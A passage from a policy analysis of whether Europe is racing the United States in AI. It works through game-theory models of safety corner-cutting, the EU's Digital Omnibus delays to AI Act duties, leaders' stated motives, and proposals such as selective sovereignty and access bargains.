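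The size of a data centre gives some indication of its purpose, since usually only training needs one huge site. There are exceptions, such as Mistral's small training cluster. Hardly anything indicates whether AI that finds software flaws is meant for defence or attack, because defenders and attackers want the same ability.

Jervis also asked whether offsetting a dollar that the other side spends on attack costs more or less than a dollar. Defending against a cut-off is cheap, because even a weaker substitute avoids most of the damage and can be provided without matching Amazon's budget. If Europeans fear a cut-off, the theory predicts a mild spiral or none.

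But some people fear that whoever first builds AI far beyond human ability will dominate everyone else. A backup model for hospitals would not protect them from that. The only defences are to build it first, to share in the winner's project, or to persuade everyone to stop. So even a little of this fear could do more to start a race than a lot of the first fear.

Washington might even gain from a less vulnerable Europe. Around 1960, some American analysts thought both sides would be safer if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better, because a country that can survive an attack does not have to react to every alarm. The drawback, as Jervis noted, is that a less vulnerable country is also harder to coerce.

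### A model of corner-cutting

The security dilemma explains why rivals build more, but not why they would build less carefully. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a small model of why they might.

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

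A team values its own success at 1, a disaster caused by any team at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity. At *e* = 0 it does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up has two options:

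- It can stay back. The leader's AI then works with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the runner-up.
- It can undercut the leader. To win, its own safety must be just below *s* − *D*, and winning that way is worth about *s* − *D*.

The runner-up stays back only if *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses

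*s* = *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is larger than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues give the same rule. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25. The runner-up then gets 0.05 whether it stays back or undercuts the leader on safety. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the runner-up would get 0.3 from undercutting and only 0.1 from staying back, so it would cut corners and win.

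| Situation | Smallest gap *D* | Enmity *e* | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| A third team joins, 0.5 behind the leader | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| The third team closes to 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 87.5% |
| Two teams with half the enmity | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |

The model shows that the leader's safety depends on the closest rival and on how much the teams mind losing, and that a team too far back to win has no effect on it. The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows how to measure a lead of 0.2 in the real world.

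### What this implies for a trailing Europe

If the United States leads, China is second and Europe is a distant third, then European efforts to catch up do no harm until Europe gets close, but after that they could do a lot of harm.

Armstrong and colleagues gave all teams the same enmity, which describes an alliance poorly, though they mention in a footnote that it could vary. If each rival has its own enmity, the same reasoning gives each rival its own limit *D*/*e*, and the leader has to stay within the lowest one. Suppose China is 0.2 behind with an enmity of 0.8, so that its limit is 0.25. If a friendly Europe with an enmity of 0.2 came within 0.1 of the leader, its limit would be 0.5, and China's would still be the lowest. At that distance, Europe would make the leader less safe only if its enmity rose above 0.4.

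Europeans who expect the United States to use powerful AI against them will mind an American success more, which raises their enmity, *e*. An order like the one of June 2026 could therefore make a later race more dangerous. But in this model, a frightened Europe is dangerous only if it is also close to the front. At 0.5 behind, even a Europe with the maximum enmity of 1 would have a limit of 0.5, well above China's.

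The model is less comfortable for supporters of European AI, because it implies that anything that lengthens the American lead, including European subscriptions to ChatGPT, makes the outcome safer. That holds only if the leader uses its lead to work on safety. The leader does so in the model because it would lose everything in a disaster, but a real company might use the lead to develop its next product.

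In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. They find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms increases total speed and makes disaster more likely if AGI arrives. Adding a European laboratory that competes for the same limited supply of Nvidia chips would be somewhat similar. But they also find that a cautious public entrant can help in some circumstances, so the effect would depend on what kind of laboratory Europe adds.

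### When capabilities are hidden

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less about each other. The table applies their formulas to teams with an enmity of 0.8 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1. The figures are averages over all possible draws.

| What teams know | Chance of disaster with two teams | With three teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 38% | 58% |
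| Only their own | 63% | 71% |
| Everyone's | 59% | 69% |

In the model, disaster is least likely when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that knows its rival is close can see that a small cut in safety could decide the race, while a team without any such information would be taking an extra risk for an uncertain gain. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the model's settings. For example, if capabilities range from 0 to 2, so that skill counts for more and cutting corners for less, the chance of disaster with two teams is 27% when each knows only its own capability and 35% when both capabilities are public.

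A third team that is far behind gives the others no reason to cut back on safety if everyone's capabilities are public. If capabilities are hidden, any third team might be close, so the others cut back on safety just because it exists. A secret European project would have that effect, but one whose chips and test scores were public would not.

These results do not show that laboratories should keep more secrets. Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that would lower enmity. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that secrecy hinders public debate about the risks. Laboratories also know their own unreleased models quite well, so they cannot have the complete ignorance that makes the first row so safe.

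### Races that last many rounds

The race in *Racing to the Precipice* ends after one choice, but in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), pairs of developers race over many rounds and copy whichever strategy earns more. Some developers always work safely, some never do, and others start safely and then repeat their rival's last move. Unsafe work is *v* times as fast as safe work, but an unsafe developer suffers a setback with probability *p* and loses its earnings.

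In a short race, the final prize outweighs everything earned along the way. Two unsafe developers finish *v* times sooner than two safe ones, but each keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − *p*. They would both do better by working safely if *v*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, which means

*p* > 1 − 1/*v*.

Safe work spreads by imitation only under a stricter condition,

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*),

because an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize instead of half. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, these limits are 33% and 78%. Above 78% the danger is great enough that developers work safely without being told to. Below 33% they all gain from speed. Between the two figures they would all be better off working safely, but imitation pushes them towards unsafe work, and this is the only range where Han and colleagues find that regulation helps in a short race.

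If the prize is far away, developers care more about steady earnings, and safe strategies do better. At a setback risk of 60%, unsafe developers took over in short races but not in long ones. So a minister who believes someone will win permanently by 2028 has more reason to accept risk than one who expects decades of competition, even if they agree about the danger.

The finding that everyone gains from speed below 33% applies only to the developers, because the model doesn't count gains and losses for people outside the race. The finding holds when a setback spreads to other developers in the race.

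In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a similar game online in pairs. Each round, players chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. A player who chose the unsafe move every round and won or tied had a 10%, 60% or 90% risk, depending on the group, of losing everything. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would matter, but the results supported neither prediction.

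The rival's last move did predict unsafe play. When a player had last chosen the safe move and the two were level, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made one. This fits Jervis's account of a spiral fairly well. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose the unsafe move more often, but in the full analysis the effect was barely significant in one version and not significant in another. The researchers found both patterns only after their predictions had failed, which they list among the study's limitations. Volunteers playing for small sums are also in a quite different position from a head of government.

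### Sovereignty as a feedback loop

None of these models includes electricity or water. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) includes both in a causal-loop diagram, a map of which quantities raise or lower others. In the diagram, a country's demand for AI creates shortages of chips, power, water and skilled staff. The country invests to relieve them, and the new capacity allows demand to grow further. If the investment comes too late, growth stalls. Foreign models and data centres can prolong growth.

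In their diagram, an arms race starts when a government's decisions come to depend on a rival's relative power. The same data centre can therefore be part of two different loops, depending on why it is built. Germany might build one because hospitals are waiting for computing time, in which case it would stop building when they had enough. If it builds because the United States has more, the only natural stopping point is the limit of the grid.

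Clancy and Naugle measure sovereignty partly as the share of a country's compute that it controls. That share can rise without any race. A country that controls 2 units of compute and rents 8 from abroad scores 20%. If it cancels the foreign contracts and builds nothing, it scores 100% but has a fifth of its previous computing power. So a government can pursue sovereignty without trying to catch up with anyone.

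The diagram has no numbers yet, so it cannot show whether the race or the shortages would have the stronger effect. It also describes a nation and a "strategic adversary", so applying it to the United States and Europe assumes a level of hostility between them that is still in question.

### One winner, one prize, and safety that costs speed

Models in which competitors cut corners on safety assume that the race has a finish line. An essay in Lawfare argues that AI does not have one, and that ideas leak so easily that a leader who speeds up often speeds up its competitors too. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and a small laboratory called OpenAI used it to overtake Google. If leads are this hard to keep, developers have less reason to take risks for them. The opposite view is that AI will soon do most AI research, and that a lead of a few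 months could then become permanent. Neither view is certain, but the argument that the race is dangerous depends on something like the second.

The models also assume that everyone wants the same prize. Europeans who fear losing access to American AI mainly want their hospitals and ministries to keep working, and a French hospital can have its own AI model without depriving an American one. A team that wants independence can accept second or tenth place if the result is good enough, so it has little "enmity" in Armstrong and colleagues' terms. Market share is different, because every contract that a European cloud company wins is one that Amazon loses, but no company wins the whole market at once.

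The assumption that safety reduces speed is partly right. Anthropic's stricter filter for Fable 5 had a downside for customers. But a gap in the old safeguards had led to the June 2026 shutdown, so better safeguards would have saved time. If each unit of safety reduced capability by only half a unit, the leader's safety in the first example would double from 0.25 to 0.5, the same effect as halving enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards methods where developers gain little by cutting corners on safety.

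Their model also leaves out harm done by the losers, since only the winner's safety affects the outcome. This is a serious omission for Europe, because a laboratory in third place can still release an AI model that helps criminals hack into hospitals.

Finally, racing may not be in a country's interest even if there is a single prize. People who favour racing usually describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the prize may be smaller than they think and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Katja Grace also argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish country.

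*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when two states would race and when they would pause. It sets the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%, based on surveys of experts who disagree widely. Both states pause if they both think a catastrophe would be bad enough, and both race if neither does, especially when they are nearly level. Between these extremes, there are cases where each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same. Jervis illustrated this kind of problem with Rousseau's stag hunt, in which the hunters would all rather catch a stag together, but one who doubts the others runs after a rabbit. There are also cases where the leader pauses and the laggard races on to overtake it, which is a reason not to assume that the leader is always the dangerous one.

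Roussel and colleagues present their model as an advance because it lets the harm from a catastrophe exceed the whole benefit of winning. The enmity parameter in Armstrong and colleagues' model already allows for much of this. A team that thinks a disaster is ten times as bad as losing has an enmity of 0.1, and a lead of 0.2 is then enough for complete safety. So the dangerous races are between teams that either do not believe in the disaster or find losing almost as bad. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that officials could come to see losing this way, and accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because lagging behind a rival seems unacceptable.

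Europe is hard to place in this debate because models of competition between states usually leave it out. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, has the United States and China as its two main players.

### Whether talk of a race does harm

In 1903 a British officer wrote a memo on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, on the border between Persia and Afghanistan. He considered what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and he recommended building. Jervis noticed that the officer left out the possibility that neither country would build one.

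In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) similarly distinguished the risks of a real AI race from the risks of describing AI as a race. They argued that the description could itself encourage developers to skimp on safety and make conflict more likely, and they wanted researchers to look for ways of talking about AI that encourage cooperation. In terms of the model above, race talk can raise enmity and make rivals seem closer than they are, and both effects lower the leader's safety even when nobody's capability has changed.

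The best-documented effect is on regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American officials and companies present weaker rules as an acceptable sacrifice for beating China. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing on the subject, said that the way to win was to innovate and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Europe serves as a warning in this argument rather than a competitor. Some people who make the argument also profit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies promoted the idea in newspaper advertisements and white papers, and quotes the investor Marc Andreessen using it in an essay against AI safety regulation.

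Smaller countries have their own version of the race, in international rankings of AI "readiness". Chatham House (2023), a British think tank, observed that many governments follow these rankings and that some have made a higher place an official goal. A ranking leads governments to ask how they compare with their neighbours instead of what their own country needs, and in Clancy and Naugle's diagram that change starts an arms race. Chatham House also noted that once people assume there is a race, it is hard for them to ask whether winning it would be good.

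This criticism can go too far. Laboratories compete for customers and chips whether or not anyone calls it a race, and a government with a real rival gains nothing by avoiding the word. The evidence is also mostly speeches and advertisements, which show how people argue for weaker rules but not how much difference their arguments made. Cruz, for example, might well have opposed European-style regulation even if China had no AI industry.

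## Is Europe in a race with the United States?

European politicians often talk about an AI race, but they may only want to sound urgent. Their record in 2025 and 2026 is better evidence. If Europe were racing the United States, three things should be true:

1. European leaders give American progress as a reason for their policies.
2. Those policies speed up after American moves.
3. Europe accepts weaker safeguards to keep up.

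Safeguards matter most here, since competition alone does not make AI more dangerous.

### The Paris summit

Governments held the first two international AI summits, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024, mainly to discuss the dangers of frontier models. France hosted the next one, the AI Action Summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025. Safety was still on the programme, but investment got most of the attention. President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, and von der Leyen launched InvestAI. She said she often heard that Europe was late to the race, but disagreed because the race was far from over.

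US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" and warned Europeans against heavy regulation. About 60 countries, including France, India and China, then signed a declaration in favour of open, inclusive and safe AI. The United States and Britain refused. Vance's speech suggests that the Americans disliked anything that looked like a step towards global rules. The British government's complaint was nearly the opposite. It said the text was too vague about global governance and avoided the harder questions of national security. The two refusals are therefore poor evidence that the countries were retreating from safety together. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a missed opportunity because it paid too little attention to the risks.

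The clearest case of a European leader responding to an American move with a similar one also came in Paris. Three weeks earlier, Trump had presented Stargate, a private plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres. Macron described the €109 billion as France's equivalent. But around half of the money or more was to come from investors in the United Arab Emirates and Canada, attracted partly by France's plentiful nuclear power. Countries compete for foreign investment like this in many industries.

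### The reasons leaders give

In her State of the Union speech in September 2025, von der Leyen said that "a European AI is essential for our future independence", according to Science|Business' *Europe’s independence hinges on innovation, von der Leyen says*. heise online's *Resilience 2.0* interprets this as a call for Europe to build its own models. Her argument for independence doesn't depend on American progress, since she could have made it even if American models had stopped improving, as long as Europeans still had to rent them.

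A year later she told the European Parliament that Europe did not need to develop frontier technology itself to get the greatest value from it. Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech Ambitions*, call this a major shift. When she turned to foreign competition in that speech, she talked about China, putting the trade deficit with it at €1 billion a day and saying that a "second China shock" had already arrived (von der Leyen, *State of the Union 2026 Address*, 2026).

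Other officials still measure Europe against America. On 30 November 2026 the EU's special envoy for AI industrial strategy said that Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, and asked for simpler rules, faster certification and more investment (Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026)). Even the later deadline, May 2028, probably falls before the first gigafactory opens. The timeline therefore makes little sense for frontier models, but more for getting AI into factories, which is also closer to the envoy's job.

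Researchers who study policy texts find a mixture of motives. Daniel Mügge, a political scientist in Amsterdam, asked in 2024 who benefits when Europe relies less on foreign platforms. According to *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of 72 works on AI sovereignty, Mügge found that EU texts have generally given more weight to competitiveness and jurisdiction (whose law applies) than to citizens' own control. The review also describes a 2021 study by Huw Roberts and colleagues, which found that EU policy statements combined appeals to European values with economic and geopolitical goals.

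Mügge's finding only partly supports the idea of a race. A government that wants competitive companies is in some kind of contest, but one that wants its own courts to have final authority doesn't need a faster model. His finding also suggests that European citizens could gain little from "sovereign" AI. For example, a patient in Montpellier has no more say over the hospital's AI assistant if a French company supplies it.

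The reasons for individual purchases have changed more clearly. *Searching for European Alternatives* (Sarkar, 2026) lists 22 decisions by European public bodies to leave the dominant software products. Cost was a stated reason for ten of the 15 decisions before 2020, and digital sovereignty for only one, in Barcelona. Digital sovereignty was a stated reason for six of the seven decisions since then. Sarkar chose prominent cases, not a random sample, so the proportions are only a rough guide. Only the entry for Copenhagen and Aarhus, which in 2025 cited uncertainty under the new administration, mentions the American government directly. Most of the 22 decisions concern office software and operating systems, and none of the listed reasons is that American AI is getting better.

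The evidence on motives therefore fits a fear of dependence better than a fear of losing a technological contest, though the two are hard to separate completely. Simpson's *How a hybrid approach to AI sovereignty is shaping EU digital policy* describes the EU as responding simultaneously to the Draghi report, weaker transatlantic cooperation and the AI race between the United States and China.

### Whether American moves speed Europe up

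Stargate may well explain the size of InvestAI's headline figure, but it explains less of the spending. InvestAI came three weeks after Stargate, which is fast for the EU. However, the Commission had been planning AI factories since 2024, and at first it expected to take its share of the money from existing programmes.

The order of June 2026 against Anthropic should have had a much larger effect, because it hit European users directly. Yet little that the EU did afterwards was quick:

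- The tech sovereignty package came nine days before the order, and one researcher quoted by Soares and Jahangir calls its cloud law "much-delayed".
- The Commission opened the call for gigafactory bids seven weeks after the order, but the organisers have since moved the deadline for some bids to February 2027.
- EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI on 13 November, five months after the order.

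That discussion took place in Dublin. António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, had said they would discuss competitiveness, AI sovereignty and international governance (The Brussels Times, *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week*, 2026). Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, and Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who now warns about the technology's dangers, briefed the leaders (Stanciuc, *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*, 2026). Macron called for faster decisions. Von der Leyen estimated that technological sovereignty would take at least €500 billion in investment and promised a financing proposal, and the leaders agreed to return to AI governance in February 2027 (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026).

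These delays are little evidence of what European leaders want, because a government can want to race and still be slow. They show that American moves have so far changed European announcements more than European schedules. In the race models, a front-runner who can see a rival's progress is under pressure only from that progress, so an announcement without chips adds no pressure.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

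The EU's AI Act sorts AI applications by risk and sets the strictest duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or AI used as a safety component in a medical device. Companies that sell these systems must manage the risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Separate duties cover general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT.

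The Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act before most of the high-risk duties had started. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, Parliament and the member states reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and it came into force on 27 July. The table follows the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Subject | Original AI Act | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring or credit checks | Duties from 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
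| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content | From 2 August 2026 | Systems already on sale get until 2 December 2026 |
| Staff training | Companies must ensure sufficient knowledge of AI | Companies must support it but need not guarantee any level |
| AI in machinery | Mostly under the AI Act | Under the machinery law, with similar requirements due by August 2028 |
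| General-purpose models | Duties from 2 August 2025 | Same date |
| Sexual images of real people without consent, and child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Ban on AI systems that make them, from 2 December 2026 |

The delay will still matter after the duties start, because a high-risk system already on sale by then does not have to meet them until its design changes significantly. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it unchanged for years. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030, but private ones have no final deadline. Most software changes often enough that this exemption may soon run out, although the AI inside a medical device may change less.

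The EU left the main duties for general-purpose models in place. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took about 94 times that number. The Commission gained the power to fine these developers on 2 August 2026, six days after the Omnibus came into force.

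The Omnibus also gave more power to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers. The Office now has sole authority over most applications built on a model from the same corporate group, which would normally include ChatGPT. It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. It can demand information, inspect premises and impose fines. Whether it can use these powers well depends on its staff. The regulation requires the Commission to provide enough staff but doesn't set a number.

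So the EU weakened or delayed safeguards, mainly for people whom AI systems judge, such as job applicants, and for users of products that contain AI. It did not allow frontier developers to test less, and reduced testing by those developers is the danger in the race models. A Spanish bank that checks its credit software less carefully may treat its customers unfairly, but it does not pressure OpenAI to release a model early.

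An earlier decision fits the idea of a race somewhat better. On the second day of the Paris summit, the Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposal for an AI liability law, which would have helped people harmed by AI win compensation in court, including from developers. The Commission said it was withdrawing the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

### Why the EU delayed its rules

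**Late standards** are the official reason for the new dates. The AI Act sets out requirements such as accuracy in general terms, and European standards bodies were supposed to turn them into technical instructions but were late. Many of the national authorities that were to enforce the rules were late too. Companies can hardly prepare for an inspection without knowing what will be checked. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* gives the same reason in its account of the May agreement.

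The Commission first proposed that the duties should start once the standards were ready, with a delay of at most 16 months (SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025)). Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, so the high-risk duties will begin even if the standards are late again. They would probably not have done this if they wanted an excuse to postpone the rules indefinitely. But late standards do not explain why the duty to train staff was softened. The regulation cites the burden on smaller companies as the reason for that change.

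**Lobbying** probably explains part of the rest. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. A Commission spokesperson said there would be no pause, but four months later the Commission proposed one. The companies got most of what they wanted on high-risk systems but no delay on general-purpose models. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, told Soares and Jahangir that the Commission had teamed up with the technology industry to deregulate.

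**American pressure** is harder to find in the Omnibus on AI. In spring 2025 the American mission to the EU objected to the draft code of practice for general-purpose models, and Washington's other complaints were mostly about the DMA and DSA. The Omnibus did little about any of these. The timing does not fit well either, since Commerce Secretary Lutnick offered lower steel tariffs in return for looser digital rules five days after the Commission made its proposal, and negotiators finished the text five weeks before the order against Anthropic. American companies that sell high-risk systems do benefit, but OpenAI and Google would probably have gained more if Washington had shaped the law.

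**Fear of falling behind** appears in the official language. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) presents the Omnibus as part of an agenda "to boost Europe's competitiveness". But that agenda covers much more than AI. Von der Leyen counts 12 omnibus proposals that together save companies about €17 billion a year. Other omnibus proposals concern farming, chemicals and companies' sustainability reports, and the Commission would have been cutting paperwork in 2025 even without the rise of AI.

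Because the standards were late, some delay was probably unavoidable. The wider wish for simpler rules, along with pressure from companies, then led to a somewhat looser law as well as a delay. Competition with American AI strengthened the case for these changes, but the law would probably look much the same without it.

### Pacing the frontier

Von der Leyen's speech of September 2026 is hard to reconcile with any claim that Europe is cutting corners. She warned about models that help hackers and models that improve themselves, and called on developers to "pace the frontier". The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) includes a plan to bring the main frontier laboratories together to discuss how Europe could support such pacing. Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reports that she also promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, Britain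 and other partners.

A region that is behind also has a selfish reason to ask for this, since a slower frontier gives it time to catch up. Her concern can still be sincere, and the effect on safety would be the same either way. A bigger weakness is that she offered a meeting but no new rules. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, praised her directness but told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still had no clear red lines and no independent evaluation of the most powerful systems. Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface cautioned that frontier expertise, including the ability to evaluate AI systems, builds on itself. She said Europe needs enough technical depth in models and hardware to keep any advantage in applied AI. This complicates the case for leaving the frontier to others, because a regulator with no experience of large models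 may have to rely on American laboratories' claims about what their models can do.

### Four readings of Europe's role

People who agree on most of these facts still disagree about what Europe is doing.

| Reading | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Europe is too far behind to race | American laboratories ignore European progress, and Europe gradually gives up on frontier models |
| The race is between the United States and China, and among American laboratories | Americans give China or each other as their reason to hurry, even if Europe improves |
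| Europe competes over adoption and rules | Money and looser rules go mainly to companies that use AI, and quarrels with Washington are about contracts and fines |
| Europe adds a third competitor | Public money pays for frontier training, duties on developers weaken, and Americans cite Europe as a reason to hurry |

Europe has a small share of the world's compute, which supports the view that it is too far behind to be in a race with the United States. The main evidence against this view is that Mistral has nearly caught up with the best open-weight models at coding while using very few chips.

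The evidence for a race between America and China is mostly what Americans say. Soares and Jahangir note that American officials and some executives answered calls for a slowdown in September 2026 by warning of a Chinese advantage. Those warnings were not about Europe. American laboratories are also so closely matched that a European rival would have to come very near the frontier to become OpenAI's main concern. On this view, Europe could triple its spending on AI and barely change the pace of frontier development.

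Events since September 2026 look most like a competition over adopting AI. Von der Leyen said on arriving in Dublin that Europe should use the data from its strong manufacturing industry (B.T.'s *Von der Leyen vil bruge industridata til at få Europa frem* (2026)). The Commission has planned initiatives for AI in health, transport, food, manufacturing, and defence and space. The Omnibus also fits this description, since it gave most of its relief to companies that sell or use AI for particular purposes. The quarrels with Washington over fines and public contracts fit it as well.

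Some of Europe's best-known founders want Europe to be a third competitor, and in October 2026 they publicly objected to the idea of leaving the frontier. *冯德莱恩想放弃追赶中美，欧盟企业不干了* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 观察者网, relays Politico's account of the dispute. Mensch argued that a Europe that only builds applications on foreign models will get the leftovers and run a serious trade deficit. Jarek Kutylowski, who runs the German translation company DeepL, pointed out that software companies now spend on AI models some of what they used to pay engineers. Without European models, part of that money goes to America. Max Junestrand, the head of the Swedish legal AI company Legora, replied that building a competitive frontier laboratory now seemed very unrealistic, and that Europe should put its resources into using the technology.

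All three have a commercial interest. Mistral sells models, while Legora builds products on them and wants the best ones, wherever they come from. But Mensch and Kutylowski talked mostly about trade and dependence, and neither man's argument requires Europe to finish first, since even a good European model in fifth place would keep some of the money in Europe.

Europe is still trying to build large models. The planned gigafactories are big enough to train them, and a group of companies led by Italy's Domyn is training a model that will cover all the EU's official languages, which it intends to open to the whole of Europe. If the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034 pays for large-scale frontier training, or if the Commission starts excusing Mistral from safety testing so it can keep up, the case that Europe is a third competitor will become much stronger. By early December 2026, neither had happened.

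## Ways to reduce dependence without speeding up a race

A European government can become less dependent on American AI without trying to build the most capable model first. If the race models are right, a European policy is dangerous when it brings another laboratory close to the lead or makes the leading countries more hostile to each other. Europeans are debating at least five proposals, and some carry much more of this risk than others.

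### Building only what Europe cannot bear to lose

Under selective sovereignty, governments identify the services they could not do without and pay for European alternatives. ECFR calls its version "just enough". It would start with public administration and defence, and leave farming, education and tourism mostly on American technology. The European alternatives would compete with American products in the open market, because ECFR sees no point in replacing a foreign oligopoly with a European one.

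ECFR would concentrate on four technologies where it thinks a cut-off would hurt most. It leaves out telecoms equipment, for example, because Europe already has Nokia and Ericsson.

| Technology | Within two years | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Space | – | Public funding up from under €12 billion (2023) to €60 billion, and a reusable rocket |
| Chips | More of the ordinary chips that cars and machines use | A European chip-design industry |
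| Cloud | European providers for sensitive uses, and no fees for moving data out | Quotas for European suppliers in public purchasing |
| AI | One set of company rules across the EU, and InvestAI money for open-source models | 5% of world AI compute, then 10% |

The Commission's June 2026 package already includes some of this. The plan for chips has little to do with AI, since it covers ordinary chips, which cannot run a large model. ECFR wants these chips mainly to reduce dependence on China.

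The first step of the compute target might only require Europe to keep its current share of the world's AI compute, since by Lagarde's count it already hosts 5%. That is harder than it looks, because if the world total keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, Europe will need about eleven times as much compute after two years to stay at 5%. ECFR does not insist that Europeans own all of this compute.

In *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective* (September 2026), the legal scholar Anu Bradford argued for a similar middle course. She calls total technological sovereignty an illusion, but does not want Europe to accept being a vassal. The French think tank Digital New Deal had already examined 25 national AI strategies. It found most countries "structurally dependent" on a few suppliers of chips, cloud and models despite heavy investment, as Szczepanski reported in *AI: Europe Doomed to Manage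 Its Dependence* (2026).

Selective sovereignty addresses the fear of a sudden cut-off fairly well and the fear of foreign access to data even better, but it does less for people who fear exclusion from an AI economy. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* (2026) reports that the more than 100 experts consulted by the AI Office described weaker models as an imperfect substitute for frontier ones. For example, a bank defending itself against the latest hacking tools may need a newer model, though a tax office can manage with last year's.

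It is also hard to keep the list short, because every industry can argue that it is vital, and a ministry that moves to a European cloud may find that its payroll contractor runs on Amazon's. *AI and the European Union’s Digital-Sovereignty Trap* (2026), from the International Center for Law & Economics, an American free-market research centre, objects to choosing suppliers by nationality at all. It recommends that Europe build data centres and power lines faster and strengthen its position within the American-led system for advanced chips. Its advice on building is compatible with ECFR's plan, but its advice on suppliers would not reduce the risk of an American order.

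A backup cloud for government ministries would hardly worry American AI laboratories. Washington might still object to the procurement rules, so ECFR suggests offering concessions, such as helping the United States keep its advantage in the most advanced chips, and saying little in public about American dependence. The precedent is Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system. American officials feared that in a war they could not jam Galileo's signal without also jamming their own military signal. In 2004 the EU agreed to change Galileo's signal and still got its own system.

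### Trading sites and markets for access

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) starts instead with the American models that Europeans most want to keep using. It treats guaranteed access to frontier AI as crucial and concentrates on foreign models because a successful European frontier project would be extremely expensive. A group of experts wrote it between May and September 2026, and its supporters include Philippe Aghion, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Margrethe Vestager, a former EU commissioner. The strategy aims for Europe to have 15% of the world's AI compute by 2030, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*.

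A bargain might work like this:

1. Governments offer sites with quick permits and enough electricity.
2. An American laboratory signs a long lease and runs its models there.
3. The laboratory promises European customers the same models as Americans, at the same time and on the same terms.
4. Washington promises not to stop the service, or at least to give notice.

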